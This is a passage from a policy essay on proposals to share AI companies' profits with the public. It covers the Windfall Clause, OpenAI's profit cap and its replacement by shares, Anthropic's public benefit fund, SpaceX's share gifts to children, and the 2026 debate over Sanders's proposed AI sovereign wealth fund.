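Firms can also sign before they know who is ahead. With two firms, an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 2, the model gives a 23% risk of disaster, and the firms would pledge the whole prize as long as d is no more than about 0.4. With five firms, the risk rises to 45% and they would accept a d of up to about 0.67, which means they would sign even if they would rather see a rival win and keep the money than see it go to the chosen causes. In this model, firms are more willing to sign when the race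 is more dangerous.

Bova and colleagues also find that most firms would still prefer having the clause after learning their positions, although the leader might want to weaken it. A leader far enough ahead to be completely safe without the clause has nothing to gain from signing.

The model ends when the race does, so it doesn't cover whether the winner keeps its pledge. In the example, a winner that pays what it pledged gets 0.83, and one that breaks its promise gets 1. If rivals expect the winner to break its promise, losing is as bad as it was without the pledge, and they go back to cutting corners. Bova and colleagues argue that firms would have a powerful reason to find a credible way to commit, but they assume in their model that one exists.

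*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also models when firms release advanced AI, and reaches a similar conclusion. If two rivals split the prize equally, neither gains by releasing its AI too early. But that result depends on the losing firm receiving a share, and O'Keefe and colleagues would send the money to other people.

### Moving the profits elsewhere

A firm that owed hundreds of billions of dollars would have good reason to look for loopholes, such as moving its profits to a sister company that had not signed the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues would prevent this by binding the parent company and counting the profits of all its subsidiaries.

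The firm could not avoid the clause by selling its AI to a buyer that had not signed, because the sale price would itself count as profit. Suppose the AI were worth $3 trillion to the firm and the clause would take $2 trillion of that, leaving shareholders $1 trillion. A $2 trillion offer might tempt them, but the clause would take most of that too, so they would lose by accepting anything less than $3 trillion.

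These replies deal with transfers of property, but much of an AI company's value lies in its staff, who can leave. Anthropic's founders, for example, came from OpenAI. Researchers who left could start a new company, and the old firm's promise would not bind it.

A firm can also postpone its profits. Anthropic's recent operating loss, for example, was partly due to its own choices about pay and donations. O'Keefe and colleagues consider basing the payment on a firm's market value instead, since shareholders would resist attempts to lower it. But the firm might then owe money in a year when it made no profit.

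### Rivals that do not sign

Investors might prefer a firm that had made no such promise, because they would keep more of its profits. The most public-spirited firms would then find it harder to raise money, and a less scrupulous rival might win the race. O'Keefe and colleagues say the clause may not be worth pursuing if this problem cannot be solved.

Their best answer is to let the firm pay the distributor in non-voting shares and offer new investors shares with a stronger claim on the profits. This would protect the new investors at the distributor's expense, and a firm that raised most of its money this way after signing could leave the distributor with very little.

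Bova and colleagues propose that the clause take effect only once every competitor has signed. No firm would then lose by signing first, but any firm, including foreign firms and those that joined the race later, could block the agreement by refusing to sign.

The clause could also discourage investment by the firms that sign. Norway's oil tax largely avoids this problem because the state in effect pays most of the cost of each new project, but the Windfall Clause has no such provision. In the 20% band, a project that would have returned 10% a year would return 8%. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a firm in this position would still have vast sums to invest, and that by then sharing the gains might matter more than increasing them.

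### A firm too powerful to sue

A company that earned more than 1% of world output could hire the best lawyers, lobby for new laws or bribe officials. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that no contract is completely safe from these tactics. They suggest choosing a country with reliable courts, making the firm pay the distributor's legal costs, and giving the distributor part-ownership of the firm and access to any AI that might help the firm win in court. These measures would help in an ordinary lawsuit, but they depend on judges the firm has not corrupted and a government willing to enforce the verdict.

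CIP argues that governments would probably step in long before then. The revenue of the Bell System, the American telephone monopoly, peaked at just under 2% of US national income in the 1970s, and the government later broke it up. The British Crown eventually took over the East India Company, which had its own armies. If governments treat AI companies the same way, no firm may ever earn enough to owe much under the clause.

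### Taxation and early ownership

A government strong enough to break up such a company could also tax it. A tax applies to every firm, including those that would never volunteer, and elected politicians decide how to spend the money. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxes are often more legitimate. Their main argument for the clause is that a national tax mostly benefits the country that collects it, probably a rich one, while the clause could pay people anywhere. They also think a voluntary promise is easier to obtain than a global tax. If a fair global tax were ever adopted, they would let it replace the clause.

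*The Windfall Clause* tells firms that signing might make heavy taxes less likely, which could leave the public worse off. A firm earning $500 billion in profit would give away $3.7 billion under the clause, while raising its tax rate by one percentage point would bring in $5 billion. If signing helped the firm avoid even that small increase, the public would lose more than it gained, though the losses would fall on the firm's home country and some of the gains would go abroad.

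CIP's main complaint is that the clause does nothing until wealth is already extremely concentrated. By then, a few tens of thousands of employees might be deciding how to share money among billions of people, many of whom AI had put out of work. CIP understates the size of the donation. A firm with profits equal to 10% of world output would give away about 18% of those profits, not the 1.81% CIP reports, which is the donation as a share of world output. CIP's argument about timing still holds, since such a firm would keep more than four fifths of its profits and all of its political influence.

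The clause is easier for owners to accept because they give up nothing today. O'Keefe and colleagues mention a compromise in which a charity would hold bonds that convert into shares once the firm's profits pass a threshold. The charity would have a claim on the firm from the start but would still have to wait for the money.

### Whether any firm has signed

No AI company appears to have adopted a windfall clause. The Metaculus forecasting question *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause* (2020), which covered the period to 2025, resolved as "no" in February 2025. OpenAI, which helped fund O'Keefe and colleagues' work, has not adopted one.

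Timing may be part of the reason. In 2020 signing would have cost AI companies very little, but few people were pressing them to share their profits. By late 2026 public pressure was much greater, but enormous profits also looked more likely, so the same promise would cost more.

Some of the work has moved towards governments. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, describes the Windfall Trust as a project that set out to design a fund, owned by all of humanity, that companies could pay into under such clauses. The Windfall Trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* offers policymakers a guide to possible responses if AI disrupts the economy.

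Anthropic made a different kind of promise in October 2026, when it said it would commit 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund within the company if its stockholders agreed (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*).

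## Profit caps and share pledges at OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX

No AI company appears to have signed a windfall clause, but OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX have each promised some of their wealth to the public in other ways. OpenAI capped its investors' returns and gave a nonprofit the right to anything above the cap. The nonprofit later exchanged that right for shares. Anthropic put shares into a fund, and its founders pledged to give away most of their own. SpaceX and its chief executive, Elon Musk, promised shares to American children. SpaceX counts as an AI company because it owns xAI, which makes the Grok models, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* notes.

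What each promise is worth depends on its trigger, its size, who picks the recipients and who can undo it.

| Promise | Trigger | Size | Who chooses recipients | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cap, 2019–2025 | Investors reach their maximum return | Everything above the maximum | The nonprofit's board | OpenAI, which removed it in 2025 |
| OpenAI Foundation's shares | None, as it already owns them | About $275 billion | The foundation's board | Nobody easily, because a charity owns them |
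| Anthropic's fund | None for the first 5%, then a rising share price | About $103 billion | Anthropic's board | Anthropic's board, until it gives the shares away |
| Anthropic founders' pledge | None, and no deadline | About $114 billion | Each founder | Each founder |
| SpaceX shares | A child has an active account | Up to about $18 billion | Nobody, as each account gets the same | SpaceX and Musk, until they deliver |

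### OpenAI's cap on investors' returns

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In March 2019 it set up a company under the nonprofit's control so that it could raise money from investors. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return up to $1 billion. OpenAI expected to set lower limits for later investors. Anything above the limits would go to the nonprofit.

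OpenAI committed to its profit cap in advance, and the cap limited little besides windfalls. Even an investor who put the chance of success at one in a hundred could expect to break even with a return of 100 times the investment.

According to press reports in early 2023, Microsoft could recover the $13 billion it was investing and earn another $92 billion, and other investors could earn $150 billion, for a total of about $255 billion. OpenAI's nonprofit would then own the whole company. Later that year, the press reported that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate it would be about six times as high after ten years, so a company that grew slowly might never have reached it.

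### Shares in place of the cap

The cap became a problem when OpenAI needed far more money. Rivals such as Anthropic did not limit their investors' returns. Investors who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for it back if OpenAI did not change its structure within two years. SoftBank could also halve a planned $40 billion investment in 2025 if OpenAI did not restructure.

OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, allowed the plan with some conditions. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion at the time. It kept the right to appoint the company's directors.

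Later sales of new shares have diluted every existing owner's stake. OpenAI raised $122 billion in early 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, which Fortune (2026) still reported in June. If nothing else has changed the foundation's holding, it now owns about 22%, worth roughly $275 billion at November's valuation of $1.25 trillion.

The next table compares that stake with the cap for different amounts OpenAI might pay its owners over its lifetime. The third column assumes that Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, which invested $110 billion in February 2026, would have accepted a cap of five times their investment. That would have put another $550 billion of claims ahead of the nonprofit's.

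| Total paid to owners | Nonprofit's share under the reported cap | With the 2026 investors' claims added | With a 22% stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $0 | $0 | $44 billion |
| $500 billion | $245 billion | $0 | $110 billion |
| $1.25 trillion | $995 billion | $445 billion | $275 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $4.2 trillion | $1.1 trillion |

The nonprofit gave up most of what it would have gained if OpenAI became enormously successful, in return for shares that gain value with any success. If OpenAI is worth $5 trillion, the exchange costs the nonprofit more than $3 trillion. If OpenAI turns out to be only moderately profitable, the nonprofit is better off with the shares. The $3 trillion figure assumes that OpenAI could have reached $5 trillion under the cap, which its investors evidently doubted.

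The foundation also received a warrant, a right to more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. This would require growth of almost 17% a year and a valuation of at least $5 trillion. The price has already roughly doubled. OpenAI described the extra shares only as "significant", so outsiders cannot calculate how much of the cap the warrant restores.

The foundation's board decides who benefits. The foundation first committed $25 billion to health research and protection against risks from AI, with no deadline for spending it. At the time of the restructuring, almost all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. Directors who serve on both boards may hesitate to sell shares or vote against management.

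Still, the shares belong to a charity, so its directors cannot give them back to investors, and an attorney general can sue if they try. The cap had weaker protection. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. The nonprofit had full legal control of the company but could not use that control against people the company needed. Two years later it agreed to give up the cap.

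### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced its fund on 18 October 2026, a month before it sold shares to the public. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic committed 5% of its shares, subject to stockholder approval. The board could add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. The announcement did not give the baseline.

The securities filing of 26 October gives the terms, which Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) quotes. The baseline is the flotation price, which turned out to be $83. To reach a milestone, the shares must close above the threshold on at least 90 of the last 120 trading days, and their average price over the ten days before any new issue must also be above it.

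The same filing reports that Anthropic had already contributed 846,840,960 shares to the fund. It does not mention a stockholder vote, and Token Runner could not establish whether one took place. A private company can get its stockholders' written consent within days, so they may have agreed between the two dates.

The fund's shares were worth $70 billion at the offer price and about $103 billion at the 3 December price of $122.14. The first milestone is $124.50. Even if the price passed that level in early December and stayed above it, the 90-day condition would delay any addition until about April 2027.

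The example below starts from 18 billion shares, the larger of the two counts that the press used at the flotation.

| Share price | Company's value | Fund if the board adds nothing | Fund if the board always adds 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $83.00 | $1.5 trillion | $70 billion | $70 billion |
| $124.50 | $2.2 trillion | $105 billion | $150 billion |
| $186.75 | $3.4 trillion | $158 billion | $294 billion |
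| $280.13 | $5.0 trillion | $237 billion | $546 billion |

After three milestones the fund would own about 10% of the company. Its share would grow with the company's success, as a firm's contribution does under the Windfall Clause, but the growth would depend on the share price, so the company would not need to make a profit first. More than half of the $546 billion in the last row would come from additions that the board can decline to make. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the escalating stock awards that technology companies often give executives, and says it is directing that equity to the public instead.

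### Shares that the company still owns

Anthropic creates new shares and pays no cash, as companies would have done under Rudolf Meidner's plan for Sweden. But Meidner's plan would have given the shares to union-controlled funds, while Anthropic's fund is a subsidiary that it owns outright.

Suppose a company has 95 shares held by investors and five held by its own subsidiary, and it pays out $100. The subsidiary's $5 returns to the company, which can pay it to the investors, so they receive the full $100, as if the five shares did not exist. The investors lose money only if the subsidiary gives the shares away, or sells them and spends the proceeds on somebody else. The filing accordingly leaves the fund's shares out of the share count for accounting purposes.

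Until the directors approve a governance structure for the fund, Anthropic's board decides who receives money from it, and the fund may donate or sell the shares. Anthropic has mentioned large grants to nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups, possibly including workers harmed by AI. It has promised not to use the shares for lobbying or political giving.

Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that a trust with no financial interest in Anthropic elects four of the company's seven directors. This makes the board more independent than most. However, the founders' special share carries a majority of the vote for the other three seats, and Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

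Outsiders have little legal power over the fund. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the public good alongside investors' interests. A law professor quoted in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) contrasts this with Twitter, whose directors had to accept Musk's very high offer in 2022 whatever they thought of him. Directors of a public benefit corporation might have been able to refuse. The same freedom makes it easier for Anthropic's directors to defend a gift of 5% of the company. But Delaware law allows only shareholders with a sizeable holding to sue over how directors strike this balance, so a worker who hoped for a payment from the fund could not sue.

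### The founders' 80% pledge

At the offer price, the 80% of their stock that the founders pledged to give away was worth $114 billion, more than the fund held that day. Each founder would keep about $4 billion in stock.

The pledge has no deadline, and each founder can choose the recipients or change their mind. The founders' majority of the general vote comes from the special share described in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so they could donate every other share they own without losing control of the company. A donor can also keep the votes attached to donated stock. Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, votes the shares of two charities.

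Anthropic says that about 20% of its shares will go to the public good through the fund, the founders' pledge and employees' donations, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). The fund accounts for 5 points and the founders' pledge for about 8, which leaves about 7 for employees' donations and the company's matching gifts. About half of the staff take part. Anthropic already records the matching gifts as a cost in its accounts ($541 million in 2025), while the founders' pledge is a statement of intention.

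### SpaceX shares for American children

On 19 October 2026, the day after Anthropic announced its fund, Musk said every American child would receive one SpaceX share. *Musk to gift SpaceX shares to American children* (Goswami, 2026) put the cost at about $10.8 billion, or roughly 1% of Musk's holding. On 25 November he doubled the offer to two shares, one from SpaceX and one from himself. The shares will go into Trump Accounts, the children's investment accounts created by a 2025 federal law.

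At that day's price of $127.44, two shares for each of nearly 70 million accounts would be worth almost $18 billion, or $255 a child (Lin, 2026, *Elon Musk vows SpaceX share for 'all kids in America every year'*). The price had fallen about 13% since the first offer, during a sell-off in AI-related stocks (Berkowitz, 2026, *Musk makes $18 billion SpaceX stock pledge for every kid in America*). The children will own a small part of a company that combines rockets, satellites and AI, and can't choose to own only the AI business.

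SpaceX will issue its half of the shares as new stock, so existing owners bear the cost. About 70 million new shares on top of 13.58 billion reduce everyone's stake by about 0.5%, or about $50 for an investor with $10,000 in the company. Musk owns roughly 45% of SpaceX and bears $4 billion of this $8.9 billion cost. He is also giving $8.9 billion from his own holding, so he would pay about $12.9 billion of the gift and other shareholders about $4.9 billion. He would still control roughly 82% of the votes.

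At the end of November, neither SpaceX nor Musk had delivered these shares. SpaceX's were due in December. Musk's will follow in June 2027, when an agreement barring him from selling or transferring his stock expires. In a separate pledge, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, and her husband promised one share to each of more than 2 million children and planned to start giving them out in December.

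The number of recipients is also uncertain, because SpaceX limited its gift to "currently active" accounts and had not said whether these include accounts that parents have not yet claimed. The government opened more than 60 million of the 70 million accounts automatically. If SpaceX and Musk excluded all of those, fewer than 10 million children would benefit and the gift would be worth less than $2.6 billion.

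But once a share is in a child's account, it is much harder to take back than anything in Anthropic's fund. SpaceX does not own the account, and families can see what they own. They generally cannot sell the donated stock for five years or until the account's childhood period ends, whichever comes first.

Musk has since promised another share for every child every year, without explaining how this would work. At the current price it would cost $8.9 billion a year, or about 1.1% of his SpaceX holding. A child who received one share a year for 18 years would have shares worth about $2,300 at that price. Musk could afford to continue for decades but is not obliged to.

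### Speed, discretion and small sums

The best argument for voluntary gifts is that they can happen quickly. Anthropic went from an announcement to a completed transfer in at most eight days. The Swedish unions waited seven years for a law, and by then it no longer contained their share levy. Voluntary gifts also need no legislative majority, and they leave owners in control, which removes the main reason Swedish employers resisted the levy. Anthropic chose a limited liability company over a registered charity so that it could switch between kinds of giving as the effects of AI became clearer, whereas a parliament would have to amend a law to do the same.

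This flexibility is also the main weakness, because a board that can change its methods can also drop the commitment. Sarah Kreps, a technology policy scholar whom Ortutay interviewed, thinks the test will come when the public benefit "becomes costly". OpenAI kept its profit cap until it got in the way of raising money. Anthropic could face the same choice if its shares fell and it needed to pay its suppliers, since it would then own a large block of stock that it could sell.

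Critics can also point to the timing. Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, describes the pledge as coming just before a record flotation and amid growing public hostility to AI, when Anthropic had a clear interest in looking generous. The timing is less suspicious for the founders' pledge, which Anthropic dates to the company's founding, when few people had heard of it, and for SpaceX, whose shares were already trading. Motives would matter little if the gifts were binding, but a company that gives to improve its reputation may give less once the public stops paying attention.

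The sums are small when divided among everyone. If Anthropic's fund paid out all $103 billion to the 340 million people in the United States, each would receive a single payment of about $300. The OpenAI Foundation's shares would provide about $800 each. If both kept their capital and spent 4% of it a year, together they would pay each person about $45 a year, compared with at least $1,000 from Alaska's oil fund in each recent year.

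The same $103 billion could do much more if it went to fewer people. It would give a million people who had lost their jobs about $100,000 each. But somebody would have to decide who had lost a job because of AI. For now that would be Anthropic's directors, and the people they turned down could not appeal.

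## The 2026 fight over public stakes in American AI companies

Anthropic, Musk and OpenAI decided for themselves how much to share. In 2026 American politicians argued about whether the public should have a claim that did not depend on such voluntary decisions. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, wanted the public to own half of every large AI company. OpenAI reportedly offered a 5% stake. President Donald Trump liked the general idea but had published no plan by the summer. None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December.

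### A tax paid in new shares

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. Its share levy resembles the one Swedish unions wanted, but the Swedish levy would have taken about 35 years to transfer half of a typical company's shares. Sanders's would take effect 90 days after the bill became law.

A company would pay by issuing as many new shares as it already had. If it had 1,000 shares, it would give another 1,000 to the Treasury, which would then own half the company. The company would spend no cash, but every existing owner's stake would halve. The new shares would have to match the old ones class by class, so the government would get half the votes and half the profits. Anthropic would presumably have to duplicate its founders' special voting share for the government.

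The levy would apply to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips and servers, advanced robots or very large AI models. Sanders describes these as the largest AI companies, but Anthropic took in about $200 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. A robot maker whose annual sales rose from $199 million to $201 million would go from owing nothing to owing half of the company.

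The government would take half of each success without paying for any failures, which would deter some investment. An investor who puts $100 million into a start-up with a one in ten chance of success needs $1 billion from a success to break even on average. She would still invest if success meant $5 billion for the owners, because she would get $2.5 billion after the levy, but not if it meant $1.5 billion, because she would get only $750 million. Under Norway's oil tax, by contrast, the state shares the costs.

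Sanders calls the tax one-time, but it would also apply to shares that a company issued later, including those it gave to staff. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion after paying the tax and wants to raise $50 billion from new investors. It would have to give the Treasury another $50 billion in shares. Half of that cost would fall on the Treasury's existing shares and the other $25 billion on private owners. This rule would matter a great deal to companies that raise money as often as OpenAI does.

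Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to split off their AI work, so Google's AI business would have to leave Alphabet. The bill also seems to bar firms in other industries from owning shares in an AI company, which would force Amazon to give up its stake in Anthropic. Moving abroad generally would not exempt a company if the same people still owned most of it. A company that underpaid would owe 60% of its shares instead of 50%.

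Companies or their shareholders might challenge all this in court, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). The Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, and it restricts taxes on property more than taxes on activities. That may be why the bill describes the levy as an excise tax on "AI activity".

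### Seven commissioners with half the votes

A commission of seven would manage the shares, vote with them and choose directors for each company's board. Those directors could put worker welfare, public safety, competition and the environment ahead of profit, and other shareholders could not sue them for it. Half of the votes would be enough to block any decision that needs a majority of shareholders, and usually enough to win as well, because many small shareholders never vote.

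The president would appoint the commissioners, with the Senate's approval, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. No party could hold more than four of the seven seats, but a party that held the presidency and both chambers would write every list and could take a four-to-three majority. The president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. But in 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump dismiss members of other agencies who had similar protection while they challenged him in court.

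The American Action Forum, a free-market think tank, objects that government directors with the same instructions would sit on the boards of competing companies. American antitrust law forbids one person from being a director of two rivals because the rivals might stop competing. The bill prohibits the commission from coordinating them, but the think tank doubts anyone could enforce this.

### Where the cash would come from

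The senator's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5% annual payout would provide more than $1,000 for everyone in America. The bill authorises Congress to spend 5% of the fund's average value each year on direct payments, health care, education or housing, but Congress would have to vote for the money every time. Alaska's legislators have similar discretion over their dividend and have often used it to pay less.

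The fund would also hold shares, not cash. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, does not expect AI companies to pay normal dividends for a very long time, according to Mueller's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* (2026). To fund a $350 billion payout from dividends alone, the companies would have to distribute $700 billion, since the other owners would receive half. All the companies in the S&P 500 paid about $630 billion in dividends in 2024.

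The fund could instead sell 5% of its shares each year, although the bill bars payouts that require a sale. It would have to find buyers for $350 billion of stock, more than four times what Anthropic raised in the largest flotation on record. After about 14 years, it would have sold half of its holding and lost half of its votes.

Sanders's office says the companies would bear any losses in their value and the federal government would not. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but half of any fall would come out of the public's fund, and the next payment would shrink.

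### OpenAI's wealth fund and its 5% offer

OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" on 6 April 2026, two months before Sanders introduced his bill. The fund would invest in AI companies and in the businesses that use their products, and it could pay its returns directly to citizens. The proposal left policymakers and AI companies to work out how to "best seed the Fund" (quoted in Gardels, *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*), so it did not commit OpenAI to anything. The company called its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), and Tech Policy Press called the document a "policymercial".

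In 2021, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had suggested a more specific plan, in which companies above a certain size would pay 2.5% of their market value each year in shares. If they issued new shares and the fund kept them all, it would own about 22% of each company after ten years and half after about 28. That is slightly faster than under the Swedish plan for a company with a 10% profit rate. But *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman's private one-hour meeting* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026) reports that when Altman met Sanders in June 2026, he said he could not support 50%.

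On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of its shares. Axios's *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* described the talks as very preliminary and said a deal would probably need an act of Congress. OpenAI wanted other AI companies to give up similar stakes, but Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* found no indication that Anthropic, Google or Meta had agreed.

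### The administration's options

Reuters' *Three ways Trump could get a stake in AI firms* (2026) describes three routes to a government stake: a tax paid in stock, public funding in exchange for shares, and payments to citizens. The administration had already used the second. In August 2025 it took 9.9% of the chip maker Intel in exchange for about $9 billion, most of it grants Intel already expected. By July 2026 the shares had risen nearly 400%. The same approach would cost far more with AI companies, since buying 5% of OpenAI at its November valuation would take $62.5 billion.

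Trump's advisers also disagreed about who should hold the shares. Mueller reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, preferred a sovereign wealth fund. Trump had ordered a plan for one in February 2025, but officials dropped it because of concern about the national debt. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, preferred to put the shares into Trump Accounts.

Trump Accounts are investment accounts for children that opened on 4 July 2026. The government puts $1,000 into the account of each child born from 2025 to 2028, and families and donors can add more. In May, the law allowed the accounts to hold only a diversified index fund, according to Fortune (2026). Around the launch, the Treasury announced in *Treasury and IRS to Accept Philanthropic Stock Contributions for Trump Accounts* (2026) that it would accept large gifts of publicly traded stock. Musk later chose this route for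 his SpaceX shares. OpenAI could not give its shares this way until it went public.

If the government received 5% of both OpenAI and Anthropic and divided the shares among 70 million children, each child would get shares worth about $2,500. This is predistribution, since the children would own the shares before most of the expected profits arrived. But a 50-year-old who lost her job to AI would get nothing, and any shares her children received would belong to them.

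### Yearly payments under the 50% and 5% plans

Sanders's office puts half of the companies at $7 trillion, so the whole would be worth $14 trillion. If both funds paid out 5% of their value each year to 340 million people, the sums would be:

50% stake: $14 trillion × 50% × 5% ÷ 340 million = $1,029

5% stake: $14 trillion × 5% × 5% ÷ 340 million = $103

The second figure assumes that every company covered by Sanders's bill would also give up 5%. The table adds two narrower cases, with OpenAI valued at $1.25 trillion and Anthropic at $2.2 trillion.

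| Public stake | Value of stake | Yearly payout | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of all companies covered | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,029 |
| 5% of all companies covered | $700 billion | $35 billion | $103 |
| 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic | $172 billion | $8.6 billion | $25 |
| 5% of OpenAI alone | $62.5 billion | $3.1 billion | $9 |

Sanders's figure is probably too high. Investors would pay less for companies that had to give away shares whenever they raised money and whose directors could put other goals ahead of profit. Even at full value, the payment would be about the size of Alaska's recent dividends.

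### Owning the companies and regulating them

The government decides whether AI companies may release or export their most powerful models. At the time of OpenAI's reported offer, the White House was still deciding when the company could release its latest models widely. A stake would give the government a financial interest in those decisions.

Suppose regulators delay a dangerous model and AI shares fall by 10%. A 5% public stake in all the companies would lose $70 billion. A 50% stake would lose $700 billion, cutting the yearly payment by about $100 a person. Alaskans defended their fund for decades because they received cheques from it. Americans who received cheques from AI companies might oppose safety rules to protect their payments.

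David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to Trump, worries that the government would control AI. In *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026), he warns that a state-owned AI system could rewrite history, spy on Americans and make benefits depend on approved behaviour. He blames AI executives for frightening the public with predictions of mass job losses, and says he could "almost support" Sanders's plan as a punishment for their stupidity.

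Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, worries that the companies would control the government. According to Quartz, she fears that a government with a stake in OpenAI or Anthropic would want to rescue the company in a crash and, before that, be lenient on safety rules. She began asking in November 2025 for assurances that taxpayers would not bail out OpenAI. In January 2026 her office accused the company of "privatizing profits" while looking for ways to make the public pay for its failures (*Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests*, 2026).

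Sanders's bill forbids the fund from bailing out AI companies, but Congress could still rescue them with other money. The bill mainly addresses the conflict between owning these companies and regulating them by requiring the commission to promote public safety as well as financial solvency. Sacks would find that requirement worse than the conflict, since it gives politicians a say in what the companies build. Norway reduced a similar conflict in its oil industry by keeping the regulator separate from the state oil company. A similar separation would help in the United States, but the president would still appoint the people in charge of both bodies.

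A public stake could also lose the companies customers abroad. Quartz compares the risk to American suspicion of the Chinese equipment maker Huawei, since allies might question whether an AI company partly owned by Washington is independent of it.

### Company support, lobbying and election money

In June, Trump told reporters that one reason to give Americans a share in the success of AI was that "they're going to like it better." Altman had a similar interest, and investors told Axios that his offer looked like a publicity stunt or a way to win favour with the administration. The offer could still be worth something, because a company that needs goodwill may pay for it. But 5% is a modest price for a company that wants the government's permission to release its products.

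Mueller reports that executives at Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic about the idea, and that an AI lobbyist doubted that even the companies that had praised it would push for it. Anthropic had said it was exploring a "digital dividend" paid from taxes on AI, as well as investment accounts that prioritized people whose jobs were at risk, but its relations with the administration were poor after the government put export controls on its latest models in June. Republican senators were also wary. Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming called the plan a "head-scratcher", and John Kennedy of Louisiana said he trusted AI executives "like I trust the rest-stop bathroom".

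Sanders had even less support in Congress. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) still listed him as the bill's only sponsor in August. The Senate sent the bill to its finance committee the day he introduced it, and the committee had taken no recorded action since.

The industry was also spending heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised about $125 million in 2025. It favours light federal regulation and opposed Alex Bores, a Democratic candidate for the House from New York. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports stricter rules. Both groups were mainly trying to influence regulation, but spending on this scale also gives legislators a reason not to support a 50% levy. Sanders raised the subject with Altman at their June meeting,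 and according to his spokesman, Altman made no commitment.

Bores proposed a different approach, an "AI dividend" that would begin only if AI displaced large numbers of workers, and he compared it to fire insurance (Axios, *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth*, 2026). This could be easier to pass than a levy because it would cost nothing if the job losses never came. But someone would have to decide when AI had caused enough job losses to trigger it, and the companies would dispute that decision.

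### What the polls asked

The survey company Verasight asked 1,690 American adults in June 2026 about moving half of the stock of the largest AI companies into a publicly controlled fund. It found 69% in favour, and 64% when the question mentioned Sanders (Tilo, 2026, *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses*).

Other polls suggest that wording matters a great deal. In August 2025, after the Intel deal, Napolitan News Service's *Just 23% Say It Is Appropriate for Government To Take Significant Ownership* (2025) found that 23% of voters considered it "appropriate" for Washington to acquire a "significant ownership stake" in a private firm, while 56% disapproved. A day later, The Washington Times (2025) reported a survey of 600 people in which 71% supported federal stakes in companies. That survey presented the policy as a way to compete with China.

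Support for the levy could fall a long way in a real campaign. Verasight's question was about public control and named an unpopular industry, while opponents would talk about government ownership, lost investment and the effect on pension funds that hold AI shares. In the same survey, only 30% of respondents trusted the government more than leading AI developers to judge whether a model was safe.

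### Whether fear of job loss raises support

Experiments have found little sign that people who expect AI to take their jobs want more redistribution as a result. In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told randomly chosen groups of Americans that transformative AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. The nearer dates did little to change support for retraining programmes or a universal basic income. Zhang's earlier work on automation, *No Rage Against the Machines*, had a similar result.

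A 2022 study of Spanish workers by Aina Gallego and colleagues may partly explain why. Workers who worried about losing their jobs to technology were no more likely than others to want compensation, but they did want governments to slow the technology down. Sanders's plan offers both money and a way to slow AI down, because the commission could use its votes to delay products, while a 5% stake without votes offers only money.

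These experiments are weak tests of what would happen in a real wave of job losses, because reading a paragraph about a forecast is very different from being laid off or watching a neighbour be laid off. Similarly, Britain's large tax increases followed an actual war, not warnings of one.

### Majority opinion and American policy

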